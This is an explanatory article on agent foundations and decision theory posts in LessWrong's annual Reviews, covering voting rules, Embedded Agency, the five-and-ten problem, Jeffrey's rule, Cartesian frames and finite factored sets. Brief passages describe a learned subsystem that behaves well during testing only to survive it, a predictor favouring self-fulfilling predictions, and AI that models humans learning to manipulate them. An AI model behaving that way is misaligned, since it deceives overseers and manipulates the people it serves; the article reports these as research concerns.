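# Agent foundations and decision theory in the LessWrong Reviews, 2018 to 2022

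## How the Review works, and the first vote, won by "Embedded Agents"

LessWrong is an online forum for essays on reasoning, artificial intelligence and related subjects. In the LessWrong Review, held every winter since 2019–20, users review posts that are at least a year old and vote on which ones hold up. Each Review is named after the year its posts were published, so the 2018 Review ended with a vote in January 2020.

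Agent foundations and decision theory were prominent in the early votes. Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and optimization are, done in the hope of making advanced AI understandable and safe. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose. LessWrong is mostly interested in the awkward cases, where somebody else can predict the choice or a copy of the agent faces the same one. For example, if two identical programs must each decide whether to cooperate, should each reason as though it were deciding for both? The results for posts from 2018 to 2022 offer a rough check on whether these subjects became less prominent on the forum as work on large language models (AI systems trained to predict text, such as the GPT models) grew.

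### Nominations, reviews and priced votes

The first Review opened with about two weeks of nominations, and 75 posts got the two nominations needed to advance. Users then had a month to review them, and some authors reviewed their own posts. Voting lasted twelve days and was open only to the 430 users with at least 1,000 karma, the forum's running score from ordinary upvotes and downvotes.

*Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* sets out the rules. Voters first sorted posts into five buckets ("No", "Neutral", "Good", "Important", "Crucial"), and the software converted the buckets into numbers of votes, which voters could then adjust. Each voter had 500 points. The first vote on a post used 1 point, the second used 2 more, and the nth used n more, with negative votes counted the same way. Casting n votes on a post therefore used n(n+1)/2 points, so four votes used 10 points and ten used 55. *2020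 Review*, a page from a later round, gives the same formula.

The original proposal, *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, explains why each further vote on a post takes more points than the last. If every vote took the same number of points, a voter would do best by putting them all on one favourite. Because the number rises, the voter has to keep considering whether the points would do more good elsewhere, and the final ballot shows how much they care about each post as well as how they rank them.

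A single strong vote could use up most of a voter's 500 points. Somebody cast a vote of −30 against Richard Ngo's "Realism about rationality", and a commenter under the results announcement, *2018 Review*, said this took 465 points. The official rule gives the same figure, since 30 × 31 / 2 = 465. A vote of −31 would have taken 496 points and −32 would have exceeded the limit, so this was very nearly the strongest objection anyone could make. The vote was deliberate, because the organisers had limited how far the software could inflate a lone "No" from someone who voted on nothing else. That conversion was capped at 24 points, enough for a vote of −6 but not −7.

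Of the 430 eligible users, 59 voted, and 39 users wrote 120 reviews. The median post received votes from 17 people. The organisers estimated that a change of 10 to 15 in a post's score would move it about ten places, and they treated the ranking as accurate to within about ten places, and more reliable than that at the very top. By that estimate, the single vote of −30 could have pushed Ngo's essay down by twenty places or more.

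The organisers also admitted two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the page listed posts by number of nominations, fewest first, and 15 to 30% more people voted on the posts near the top. The software also counted each negative vote as if it were one point weaker, so a vote of −1 used no points and a vote of −30 would have used 435. This left 18 users over budget, and the organisers weakened each of those users' negative votes by one. A few posts moved by one place, and fewer moved by two or three. The organisers also threw out one ballot because it used 10,000 points.

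Commenters also noticed that, even without the undercharging, a voter could sometimes save points by casting negative votes. Suppose there are 50 posts and a voter gives five of them 10 votes each, which uses 275 points. Giving those five 9 votes each and the other 45 posts −1 each keeps the same gaps between posts but uses 270 points. With the undercharging, it would have used only 225. A negative vote in this system therefore doesn't necessarily mean dislike, though few people seem to have voted this way.

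In *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, the organiser who proposed the scheme accepted that many users could not personally tell good writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) from bad, but he trusted them to stay neutral or to rely on people whose judgement they respected. A high rank therefore partly reflects reputation. When the team counted the votes of users of the specialist Alignment Forum separately, "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", a post on whether the smallest program for a task could hide an unwanted optimizer, rose into the top ten.

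"Embedded Agents", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which defends MIRI's kind of theoretical work by analogy with rocketry, came second. Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" came 6th, and Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" tied for 15th. Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", a critique of one of the field's standard arguments, also made the top 15. Demski's "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" finished lower but was the only post of the 75 that nobody voted against.

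### Agents inside the world they reason about

The winning post is the opening part of a longer work, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018). According to MIRI's page for the work, they followed the 2018 release with a lightly rewritten paper in early 2019 and substantially updated every version in August 2020, after the vote.

The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good mathematical model of such an agent. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each program that could generate one by 2 to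 the power of minus the program's length, so that shorter programs count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers.

Emmy, unlike Alexei, is an embedded agent who lives in the real world. She has no controller or screen to mark where she ends and her environment begins. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She can reason about herself and change herself. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else, and those parts can break or work against each other.

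Demski and Garrabrant draw four research areas from these differences, and they regard the areas as views of a single puzzle. Decision theory is about what it means for Emmy to choose. Embedded world-models are about how she can hold useful beliefs about a world larger than she is. Robust delegation is about how she can build a more capable successor, or become one, without losing her goals. Subsystem alignment is about how to keep her parts from working against her.

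### The five-and-ten problem

Their main example in decision theory is an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should clearly take the ten, but the choice becomes a problem when the agent knows its own program and can work out what it will do. If it is certain not to take the five, then calculating the expected value of taking the five requires conditioning on an event of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

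An agent that works by logical proof goes wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe gives 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent searches at length for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I output 5, I get x, and if I output 10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. It outputs 5 if it finds a proof with x larger than y, and 10 otherwise. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and outputs 5, though one would expect no such proof to turn up.

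The argument depends on a sentence P: "if the agent outputs 5, it gets 5, and if the agent outputs 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, see that 5 is more than 0, and output 5.
2. In that case P is true. The first half holds because the universe really does pay 5. The second half holds because the agent does not output 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever follows it.
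3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can itself carry out the reasoning in steps 1 and 2, which means that it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. A theorem of Martin Löb's from 1955 says that whenever a system of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.
5. P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but the proof is sound only because the agent turns down the money. Thinking longer doesn't help, because that is how the agent finds the proof.

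Several obvious repairs fail. If the agent has no built-in default and acts on the first proof it finds about what each action pays, it takes the ten in the simple case. But if the universe's program is harder to analyse, even with the same payouts, the shortest proof is again a spurious one. An agent made slightly unsure of its own actions may reason that it would only ever turn right if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so always go left. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then teaches it the consequences of acting unpredictably, which can differ from those of a settled policy. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code, might get away with a one-off random theft but would lose the job for having a policy of stealing.

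The last case adds a predictor, which raises the part of decision theory that LessWrong has argued about longest. In a card game from the same paper, Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to answer honestly. If Alice draws low and shows the card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws high, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every game. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, recommends following the policy one would have committed to before seeing the card, which gives the better result here. But it assumes an earlier self who could foresee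 every situation, and Emmy's earlier self was too small to do that.

### Beliefs, successors and parts

The same shortage of room undermines the standard account of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and strikes out those that conflict with the evidence. Most guarantees for this method assume that the true world is on the list. An agent smaller than the world can't fit the true world on its list, so its estimates can be badly off or can swing back and forth without settling.

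The difficulty is clearest in mathematics, where an agent may know all the axioms and still not know what follows from them. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If a reasoner starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new theorem, its beliefs oscillate wildly instead of becoming more sensible. Demski and Garrabrant refer readers to "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" for more on this problem. They mention "logical induction", a 2016 result by Garrabrant and colleagues, as an early attempt at a better theory. It requires only that a reasoner avoid bets it could have recognised as losing with a modest amount of computation.

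Delegation runs into Löb's theorem again. An agent is inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, but if it trusts its future self for no reason, it can put a task off forever, always confident that it will do it later. The agent must also decide what goal to hand over, and any measurable proxy for a goal tends to diverge from it when optimized. This is Goodhart's law, and the paper distinguishes four ways it can happen. Basketball players picked for their height will be a little less skilled than hoped, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. Carrying an umbrella to make it rain fails because umbrellas are correlated with rain but don't cause it. Strong optimization can also lead to extreme cases where the correlation breaks down, or give another agent a reason to game the measure.

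Subsystem alignment is about that last danger arising inside the agent. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find a program that is itself searching for something. Demski and Garrabrant's example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. Such a program might behave well during testing only to survive it. Passing tests is also weak evidence that a program will keep behaving well. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, but we can't read its code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0, and the longest such delay grows faster with program length than any computable function.

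"Embedded Agents" argues that the basic concepts people use for agency stop working once the agent is part of the world, and that it would be bad for developers to build powerful systems while still relying on those concepts. It does not predict that a future AI will fail by taking the five dollars. It compares the work to science rather than engineering, so much depends on the hope that there is a tidy theory to find.

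### The dispute over "Realism about rationality"

Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, had challenged that hope in an essay on what he called "realism about rationality", the mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* dates the phrase to September 2018. Momentum obeys exact equations, but fitness, though just as indispensable to biology, depends on the whole organism and its surroundings, so no biologist can write it as a simple function of the organism's traits. People with this mindset find it natural that there should be an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even where they do no visible harm. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because every example so far, in humans, animals and neural networks, is messy. His doubts about agent foundations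 were closely tied to this view, though he meant the essay to explain the view more than to prove it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agency, defended the mindset in her review. She argued that sciences get messier as they move from fundamental physics towards particular things, and that a theory of planets in general should be simpler than a description of the Earth. Likewise, she argued, the abstract theory of intelligence can be fairly simple even if brains are messy. She also compared the theory she hopes for to complexity theory, which programmers can use to learn which problems will be hard and what guarantees to expect, but not to find the best algorithm. One commenter objected that better algorithms tend to be uglier, as with the faster methods for multiplying matrices. Kosoy replied that the simple method is good enough if one asks only for a running time that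 does not grow explosively. That seems a fair answer for theory, but it is less reassuring for anyone who needs the theory to describe the systems that engineers actually build.

Daniel Filan at first found the essay useful because it named a way of thinking he recognised in himself. He expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism. But his later review was negative. He wrote that he, Shah and Demski had argued at length partly because each meant something different by "realism". Shah took denying realism to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism. Demski had in mind something closer to population genetics, which uses unrealistic models but plenty of mathematics.

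In his own review, Demski called the essay a straw man of the view it criticized. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum. He did not think this weakened the case for the research, since biologists needed the theory of evolution even though they cannot write down a fitness function.

Shah's reply is the best version of the objection, because he grants that the theory may exist and asks what anyone could build with it. Engineers can stack many layers of abstraction only when each layer is precise enough that people can forget about the one below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python does not think about circuits. An imprecise theory can support conclusions one step away from it, but Shah doubted that it could support conclusions two or more steps away, and he thought real AI systems were at least that far from MIRI's theories. He also doubted that the theory would arrive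 in time to matter. Filan answered that people have built companies and constitutions on theories much vaguer than physics, and that a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above allow for it. Demski accepted Shah's question as the real point of disagreement. He was also pessimistic about the timing, but he worked on the theory anyway because he was much more pessimistic about managing without it.

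Ngo then restated his position, writing that he doubted "perfect rationality" is well defined as a limit and thought MIRI was mostly studying that limit. Demski partly agreed, but said that agent foundations researchers had inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to take it apart. *Embedded Agency* supports Demski's point, since nearly every problem in it arises because the agent is too small to meet the ideal.

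The LessWrong team later gave Kosoy $300 for her reviews of this and two other posts, and gave Ngo and Shah $50 each for their part in the discussion. Some years afterwards, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held a view very close to the one he had named and rejected.

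## The 2019 and 2020 Reviews: "Radical Probabilism" and Cartesian frames

The second Review drew more people than the first. According to *2019 Review*, the announcement of its results, 88 users voted on 116 posts. Users with less than 1,000 karma could now vote, but the organisers gave more weight to the 61 voters with more karma than that when they chose posts for a printed book. The top 15 in the announcement is based on those 61 users' votes. The organisers also noticed that the ranking bore little relation to the posts' karma, which they took as a sign that the Review was worth doing.

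Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", on how people might gradually lose control of the future to AI systems, came first. The introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", a series by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, came second. The series develops a worry from *Embedded Agency* that training might produce a program with a goal of its own.

Demski had two posts in the top 15. "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", in 3rd place, is a story about a company that builds a machine to predict everything and trains it only for accuracy. People act on predictions, so a prediction can help cause the event it describes. Training for accuracy may therefore favour self-fulfilling predictions, even though nobody intended the machine to influence events.

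"Selection vs Control", in 11th place, distinguishes two things people call optimization. A program that tests a thousand bridge designs in simulation and keeps the best one is doing selection. A thermostat is doing control, because it acts on one actual room and can't go back to try something else. An embedded agent is in the thermostat's position even if it searches internally, so results about selection may not apply to it.

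### Why "Thoughts on Human Models" ranked low

"Thoughts on Human Models", which Garrabrant co-wrote, did less well. Most concrete plans for safe AI rely on the system having a very good model of people, and the post argued that this might do more harm than good. In the comments on the results, one reader called it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts of the previous five years for people in AI safety, and was sad to see it ranked so low.

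Garrabrant was sad too, but not surprised. He had been pushing the idea at conferences for a few years, and he thought it failed mainly because neither he nor the post had a viable alternative. He then sketched a plan that he admitted was unrealistic. Researchers would learn enough about agency to say what a safe system should do with unlimited computing power. Meanwhile, they would build an AI that does science and engineering without any model of humans, have it plan how to turn Jupiter into a computer, and run the safe system on that computer. He wrote that people would focus on how unrealistic the plan was and forget the open question.

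Another commenter thought the arguments were weak. The commenter accepted that a system with a good model of people might manipulate them, but doubted most of the other risks described in the post, including that somebody could blackmail an AI by threatening the things its users value. The commenter replied that such threats work only on an AI that shares those values, and that an aligned AI vulnerable to threats is still better than an unaligned one.

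Garrabrant answered that the post had probably not conveyed his real reason. He thought it very hard to separate safe reasoning about humans from dangerous reasoning about them, whereas a rule such as "think about better transistors, and never about people" might be clear enough for overseers to check, even in a system much stronger than they are. They also argued about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the answers of a person who has AI help. Garrabrant held that learning to predict people across many situations is very close to learning how to manipulate them. The critic thought this depended on the task, since a system that works on transistors will mostly learn about transistors even with a human in the loop.

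The Review was meant to produce this kind of argument, but the argument came after the vote. A colleague of Garrabrant's, who was not an alignment researcher, had assumed that a bare endorsement would count for little and regretted not writing even a short review. The low rank may therefore be partly due to supporters not writing reviews, as well as to the missing plan.

### Two winners in 2020

The third Review was larger again. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that 400 posts were nominated and 121 of them received the written review they needed to reach the final ballot. On that ballot, 211 users cast 2,877 votes.

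microCOVID.org, a calculator for the risk of catching COVID from everyday activities, won the overall vote by a huge margin. It stayed first even when an organiser gave high-karma users three times the weight of other voters. But users with at least 1,000 karma preferred Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. Alignment Forum members, who had favoured a theoretical post more than other voters did in the first Review, now put Cotra's report well ahead of everything else.

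Theory still did fairly well. Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization" came 10th or 11th, depending on the voters. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when disturbed along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley fits the definition, but a satellite in orbit doesn't, because a nudge puts it into a different orbit. The definition doesn't require identifying which part of the system is the agent, so it suits agents that are part of their world. One reviewer found the perspective useful but had reservations about the applications Flint claimed for it.

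The printed collection from this Review contains 43 essays. According to *Book Launch*, they include Demski's "Radical Probabilism" and "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", Garrabrant's introduction to Cartesian frames, and an introduction to infra-Bayesianism by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor. Flint's post is not among them, but LessWrong's file of winning posts, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, includes it along with several other theoretical posts, such as those on Cartesian frames, utility functions and infra-Bayesianism. A place in the book is only a rough guide to a post's score, because the editors also considered length and whether a post worked in print.

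### Jeffrey's rule

Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (August 2020) is his second attempt to explain the ideas in "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", a post from the first Review. Readers had liked the earlier post, but he didn't think it had changed many minds. This time he explained the ideas mostly through the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had reached similar conclusions decades earlier.

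Demski breaks the standard Bayesian view, which Jeffrey called "dogmatic probabilism", into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent has beliefs that can change over time.
2. At any one time, those beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give the agent a reason to change them.
4. Once the agent has observed something, it is certain of it.
5. Observing something leaves the probabilities conditional on it unchanged. If the agent thought rain 80% likely given a wet pavement, it still thinks so after seeing that the pavement is wet.

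Under all five assumptions, an agent that observes B must set its new belief in any claim A to its old probability of A given B. Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and replaced the others with a single requirement, that nobody be able to make a "Dutch book" against the agent, meaning a set of bets the agent would accept that together guarantee it a loss.

Dropping the fourth assumption alone gives a modest extension of Bayes. Suppose someone glances at a pavement at dusk and can't be sure that it is wet. If the B's are the possibilities that the glance bears on, P is the old probability and P′ the new one, then Jeffrey's rule is

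P′(A) = Σ P(A | Bᵢ) P′(Bᵢ).

Suppose the observer gives rain a probability of 0.8 if the pavement is wet and 0.1 if it is dry, and at first gives "wet" a probability of 0.2. The probability of rain is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. The glance raises the probability of "wet" to 0.7, so the probability of rain becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59. An ordinary Bayesian update on the state of the pavement could only have moved the probability of rain to 0.8 or 0.1.

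A defender of the standard view would say that the observer is certain of something, such as how the pavement looked, and should update on that. In a dialogue Demski wrote between the two sides, Jeffrey asks what exactly the observer is certain of. It can't be the light reaching the eye, he argues, because nobody knows it in detail. It can't be the signals in the retina either, because the eye processes them before the brain receives anything, and every later stage adds noise.

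Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of updates matters. Demski starts with two claims, A and B, that are each 50% likely and somewhat correlated. Raising B to 60% and then A to 60% leaves A at 60% but pushes B to about 61.5%. In the opposite order, A ends at about 61.5% and B at 60%. Jeffrey regarded this as a fault, and he and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe uncertain evidence by its strength. Under this method, which Demski calls "virtual evidence", the agent multiplies the odds by a ratio, here 3 to 2 for each claim. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, and both claims end at about 62%.

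The method is also useful for combining expert opinions. In Demski's example, someone wants to know whether aliens made an ancient artefact. A metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's reading of the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two judgements are independent, together they favour Earth by 2 to 1. Someone who began at 3 to 1 for Earth should move to 6 to 1, without needing to understand either expert's evidence.

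### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Dropping the third and fifth assumptions as well is the larger break. An agent may then change its beliefs in almost any way without a new observation, although it can't raise a probability from zero. Demski calls an update "fluid" if it changes the conditional probabilities. For example, someone who thinks a famous conjecture is false might say that if they saw a convincing proof of it, they wouldn't know what to think until they had studied the proof.

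According to a well-known argument, anyone who breaks Bayes' rule is open to a Dutch book. Demski replies that this argument assumes the bookie knows in advance how the agent will update. Such inside knowledge would unsurprisingly let a bookie win, so the argument applies only to agents that can also predict their own updates.

Other constraints still hold because they concern the whole course of an agent's beliefs. One is that beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose an agent's confidence in a claim keeps swinging from well below 50% to well above it and back. While its confidence is low, the agent will accept a bet against the claim at even odds. Once its confidence is high, it will pay the bookie a small fee to cancel the bet. The bookie can repeat this every time the agent's confidence falls and rises again, collecting a fee each time.

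Ordinary Bayesians can fail this test. Suppose a Bayesian thinks that a fair coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. The evidence will return to an exact balance infinitely often, and each time the next toss will move the Bayesian from 50% to 67% confidence in one of the theories. Adding "the coin is fair" to the list of theories fixes this case, but Demski's Jeffrey replies with a coin that gives 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads and so on. A Bayesian who is ready for a coin of any fixed bias also fails on this one. Demski wasn't sure who would win this exchange of counterexamples and fixes. But the problem is again that the agent is too small for its world, and directly requiring beliefs to settle avoids having to assume that the true world is on the list.

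Two further constraints concern an agent's view of its own beliefs. Its confidence today must equal the confidence it expects, on average, to have tomorrow, since otherwise a bookie could exploit the difference. It should also learn from its record. If things it calls 80% likely keep happening 90% of the time, it should raise its estimates even if it has no theory of why they were too low. Bayes' rule alone doesn't ensure this, and Demski found it odd that so few of the Bayesians who check their own calibration had noticed.

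Jeffrey's theory does not explain where updates come from, but logical induction gives an algorithm for producing them. The algorithm runs a market in which programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and it uses the prices as its probabilities. It sets the prices so that no trader with modest computing power can exploit the market indefinitely. At any given moment the prices only approximately obey the laws of probability, so this approach loosens even the second of the five assumptions.

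It also gives a reason to want fluid updates. An agent with limited time learns things by finishing calculations. A quick test might persuade it that a large number is very probably prime, without its observing anything new about the world. Demski wrote that without this motive he couldn't really imagine being very interested in Jeffrey's theory.

He admitted that a finished version of the project should have produced new tools, such as a revised information theory, and that he had none to offer. He also told readers to keep most of their Bayesian habits, and pointed out that one can describe any change of belief as an update on suitable virtual evidence. This makes the theory less radical than its name suggests. The remaining advice is sensible but modest. For example, a person can reasonably lose confidence in a theory after a run of surprises, even without a better theory to replace it.

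Ben Pace of the LessWrong team described the post as an extension of the philosophy behind *Embedded Agency* and said it gave him a strong sense of seeing that philosophy pinned down in an argument. He gave it +4 and thought it might deserve +9 after a second reading.

### Utility functions and sets of beliefs

"An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" applies a similar treatment to values. Demski argues against the view that an agent's preferences must come from a function that takes a complete description of the world, down to its basic physical parts, and computes a score. An agent need not have such a description, and some simple preferences can't be computed this way. Someone who cares only whether a certain button is ever pressed can't calculate the score while the button is unpressed, however long they watch, because somebody might still press it. Demski proposes that agents instead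 attach expected values directly to the events they can think about, and revise those values as they think further. Pace, who had held the view Demski criticizes, called the post shocking and said he felt dread while reading it.

Infra-Bayesianism, the work of Kosoy and Diffractor, is another way to deal with a world too large for the agent to model fully. The agent holds a set of probability distributions and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. This allows it to have partial beliefs. It might be sure that every second digit in a stream is zero and assume nothing about the others, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would need a probability for every possible stream. The theory can also handle problems with predictors, originally through the "Nirvana trick", which assigns infinite reward to any case where the agent proves the prediction wrong. An agent preparing for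 the worst then ignores such cases. In a review of their own introduction, one of the authors wrote that the trick had looked like a hack but now followed naturally from the theory. Another reviewer named the series as a favourite among the year's agent foundations work, "and I say this without actually understanding it", and was probably not the only voter who took the mathematics on trust.

### Cartesian frames

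Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, from October 2020, opens by criticizing the usual models of agency for taking the agent and its environment as given, with a fixed channel between them, and for using only one way of dividing the world into variables. His alternative starts from a set of possible worlds and adds the agent's point of view.

A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a map that assigns a possible world to each pair. One can write it as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Here is a frame for somebody deciding about an umbrella:

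| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Always carry it** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Never carry it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Carry it only in rain** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Carry it only in sun** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent can *ensure* a fact if at least one row makes it true in every column. This agent can ensure that it stays dry by always carrying the umbrella or by carrying it only in rain. An agent *controls* a fact if it can ensure both the fact and its opposite. This agent controls whether it has the umbrella, since it always has the umbrella in the first row and never in the second. It doesn't control whether it stays dry, because it stays dry in the sun whichever row it chooses.

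The table contains no sensors, so the framework defines observing a fact as being able to make one's choice depend on it. Specifically, an agent *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first whenever the fact holds and the second whenever it does not. This agent observes the rain because it can combine any two rows in this way. Without the bottom two rows, it would have to decide about the umbrella regardless of the weather, so it would no longer observe the rain.

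It follows that an agent can never both observe and control the same fact. If it could, it would have one option that guarantees the fact and another that rules it out. Because it observes the fact, it would also have the option of doing what rules the fact out if it holds and what guarantees it if it doesn't. That option would lead to a contradiction whatever the environment did.

The same possible worlds can support many frames. One frame might treat a committee as the agent and another might treat a single member as the agent, so the boundary between agent and environment depends on the frame. That answers Garrabrant's first complaint, but it doesn't resolve the hardest question about choice. The map takes as given what would happen under every option, including those the agent will never take. The agent in the five-and-ten problem failed to work this out.

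Pace reviewed this post too, and raised his vote to +9 after thinking about it properly. The mathematics meant nothing to him the first few times, but he understood it after some examples and came to see agency as a matter of which facts a person can force to be true. He drew the personal lesson that somebody who treats constraints as fixed is giving up power over the world. This goes beyond the definitions, in which the table determines what an agent can ensure, however the agent thinks about it. Pace said he was endorsing the post mainly because it captured something philosophically important to him, and secondarily for the formal work. Within a year Garrabrant had moved on to another framework, finite factored sets.

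## The 2021 Review: finite factored sets and selection theorems

The fourth Review was again slightly larger than the one before. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted and that 149 of the 452 nominated posts reached the final ballot. "Strong Evidence is Common", an essay on everyday reasoning, came first. Two works of agent foundations theory, Scott Garrabrant's "Finite Factored Sets" and John Wentworth's "Selection Theorems: A Program For Understanding Agents", came 24th and 25th.

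Other theoretical posts ranked lower. Vanessa Kosoy's "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" came 51st, and "Saving Time", Garrabrant's companion essay to his work on factored sets, came 59th. "Can you control the past?", Joe Carlsmith's essay on decision theory, came 76th.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends Kosoy's earlier theory to an agent that has no special place in the world and must form beliefs about which computations the physical universe is running. In a self-review that won $100, according to *The 2021 Review Phase*, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to the theory is its monotonicity principle. Under this principle, roughly, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, although people seem to have such preferences.

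### Finite factored sets

AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, uses a game of chess to introduce the problem. My opponent's next move affects the outcome, my guess about that move affects my own move, and my move affects my opponent's. A diagram of these influences would contain a loop. Garrabrant wanted a way to model such situations without building in "belief" or "agency" from the start.

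His talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts with a finite set of possible outcomes. A *partition* divides the set into groups that don't overlap, so it works like a question about the outcome, with one group for each answer. A *factorization* is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one answer to each question always leaves exactly one outcome. For the numbers 0 to 3, "Is it at least 2?" and "Is it odd?" form a factorization. Answering yes to both leaves only 3, and each of the other three combinations also leaves one number.

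The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes *before* another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

For example, let X and Y be two bits, and let Z be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these three variables determine the third, so any two can serve as the factors. The whole outcome can also serve as a single factor.

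| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | X, Y | X and Y before Z |
| X and Z | X | X, Z | Z | X and Z before Y |
| Y and Z | Y, Z | Y | Z | Y and Z before X |
| Whole outcome | Whole outcome | Whole outcome | Whole outcome | None |

The four outcomes are the same in every row, but their order depends on the factorization. Garrabrant therefore uses probabilities to work out which factorization fits the world. By his "fundamental theorem," two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. A more general version covers independence given a third variable. When two variables look independent in the data, Garrabrant infers that they are orthogonal, assuming that the independence isn't a coincidence of the exact probabilities.

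Suppose a sender transmits a bit that is 1 in 60% of cases, and a faulty wire flips 30% of all bits at random. X is the bit sent, Y is the bit received, and Z is whether the wire flipped it. X and Z are independent, because the wire flips zeros as often as ones. From this Garrabrant's method infers that X came before Y:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or Z's.
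2. X and Z are orthogonal, so their histories have nothing in common. All of X's history must therefore lie within Y's.
3. The histories of X and Y can't be equal. X and Y together determine Z, so Z's history would then lie within X's. Since those two have nothing in common, Z's history would be empty, and the wire would either always flip the bit or never do so.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. The received bit is 1 in 60% of the cases where the wire doesn't flip the bit and in 40% of the cases where it does, so Y and Z are not independent.

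### How the method compares with causal graphs

Judea Pearl's method of causal inference starts from a list of variables and their joint probabilities, and uses the pattern of independence among them to draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Garrabrant called it the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein, but he thought its conclusions depended heavily on which variables were listed. Given only the sent and received bits, which are correlated, Pearl's method can't determine which came first. Garrabrant's method can infer the order, because it treats their XOR as a variable like any other. But Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that Garrabrant's can't, because it assumes more about which variables are basic.

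A commenter, cousin_it, pressed Garrabrant on what the inferred order means. The first objection was that coincidences can mislead the method. Half of all people are above median height and half are above median age, so however height and age are related, knowing whether someone is above one median doesn't change the probability that they are on the same side of both. The method would put height before age and also age before height. Garrabrant replied that one shouldn't use it with probabilities of exactly one half, and that Pearl's method also assumes such coincidences don't occur.

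The commenter's other example is harder to answer. Alice looks inside three envelopes, and Bob looks inside those three and seven more. Alice's knowledge comes "before" Bob's because it depends on fewer envelopes, even if Bob opened all ten first and then told Alice what was in three of them. The commenter concluded that "before" meant something like "depends on fewer basic facts". Paul Christiano agreed that it wasn't quite right to call the relation causal, and Garrabrant said this was partly why he spoke of time. When asked what a scientist could conclude from such an order, Garrabrant wrote that he didn't have a great answer, "which isn't a great sign", then listed several reasons why it still felt like time to him.

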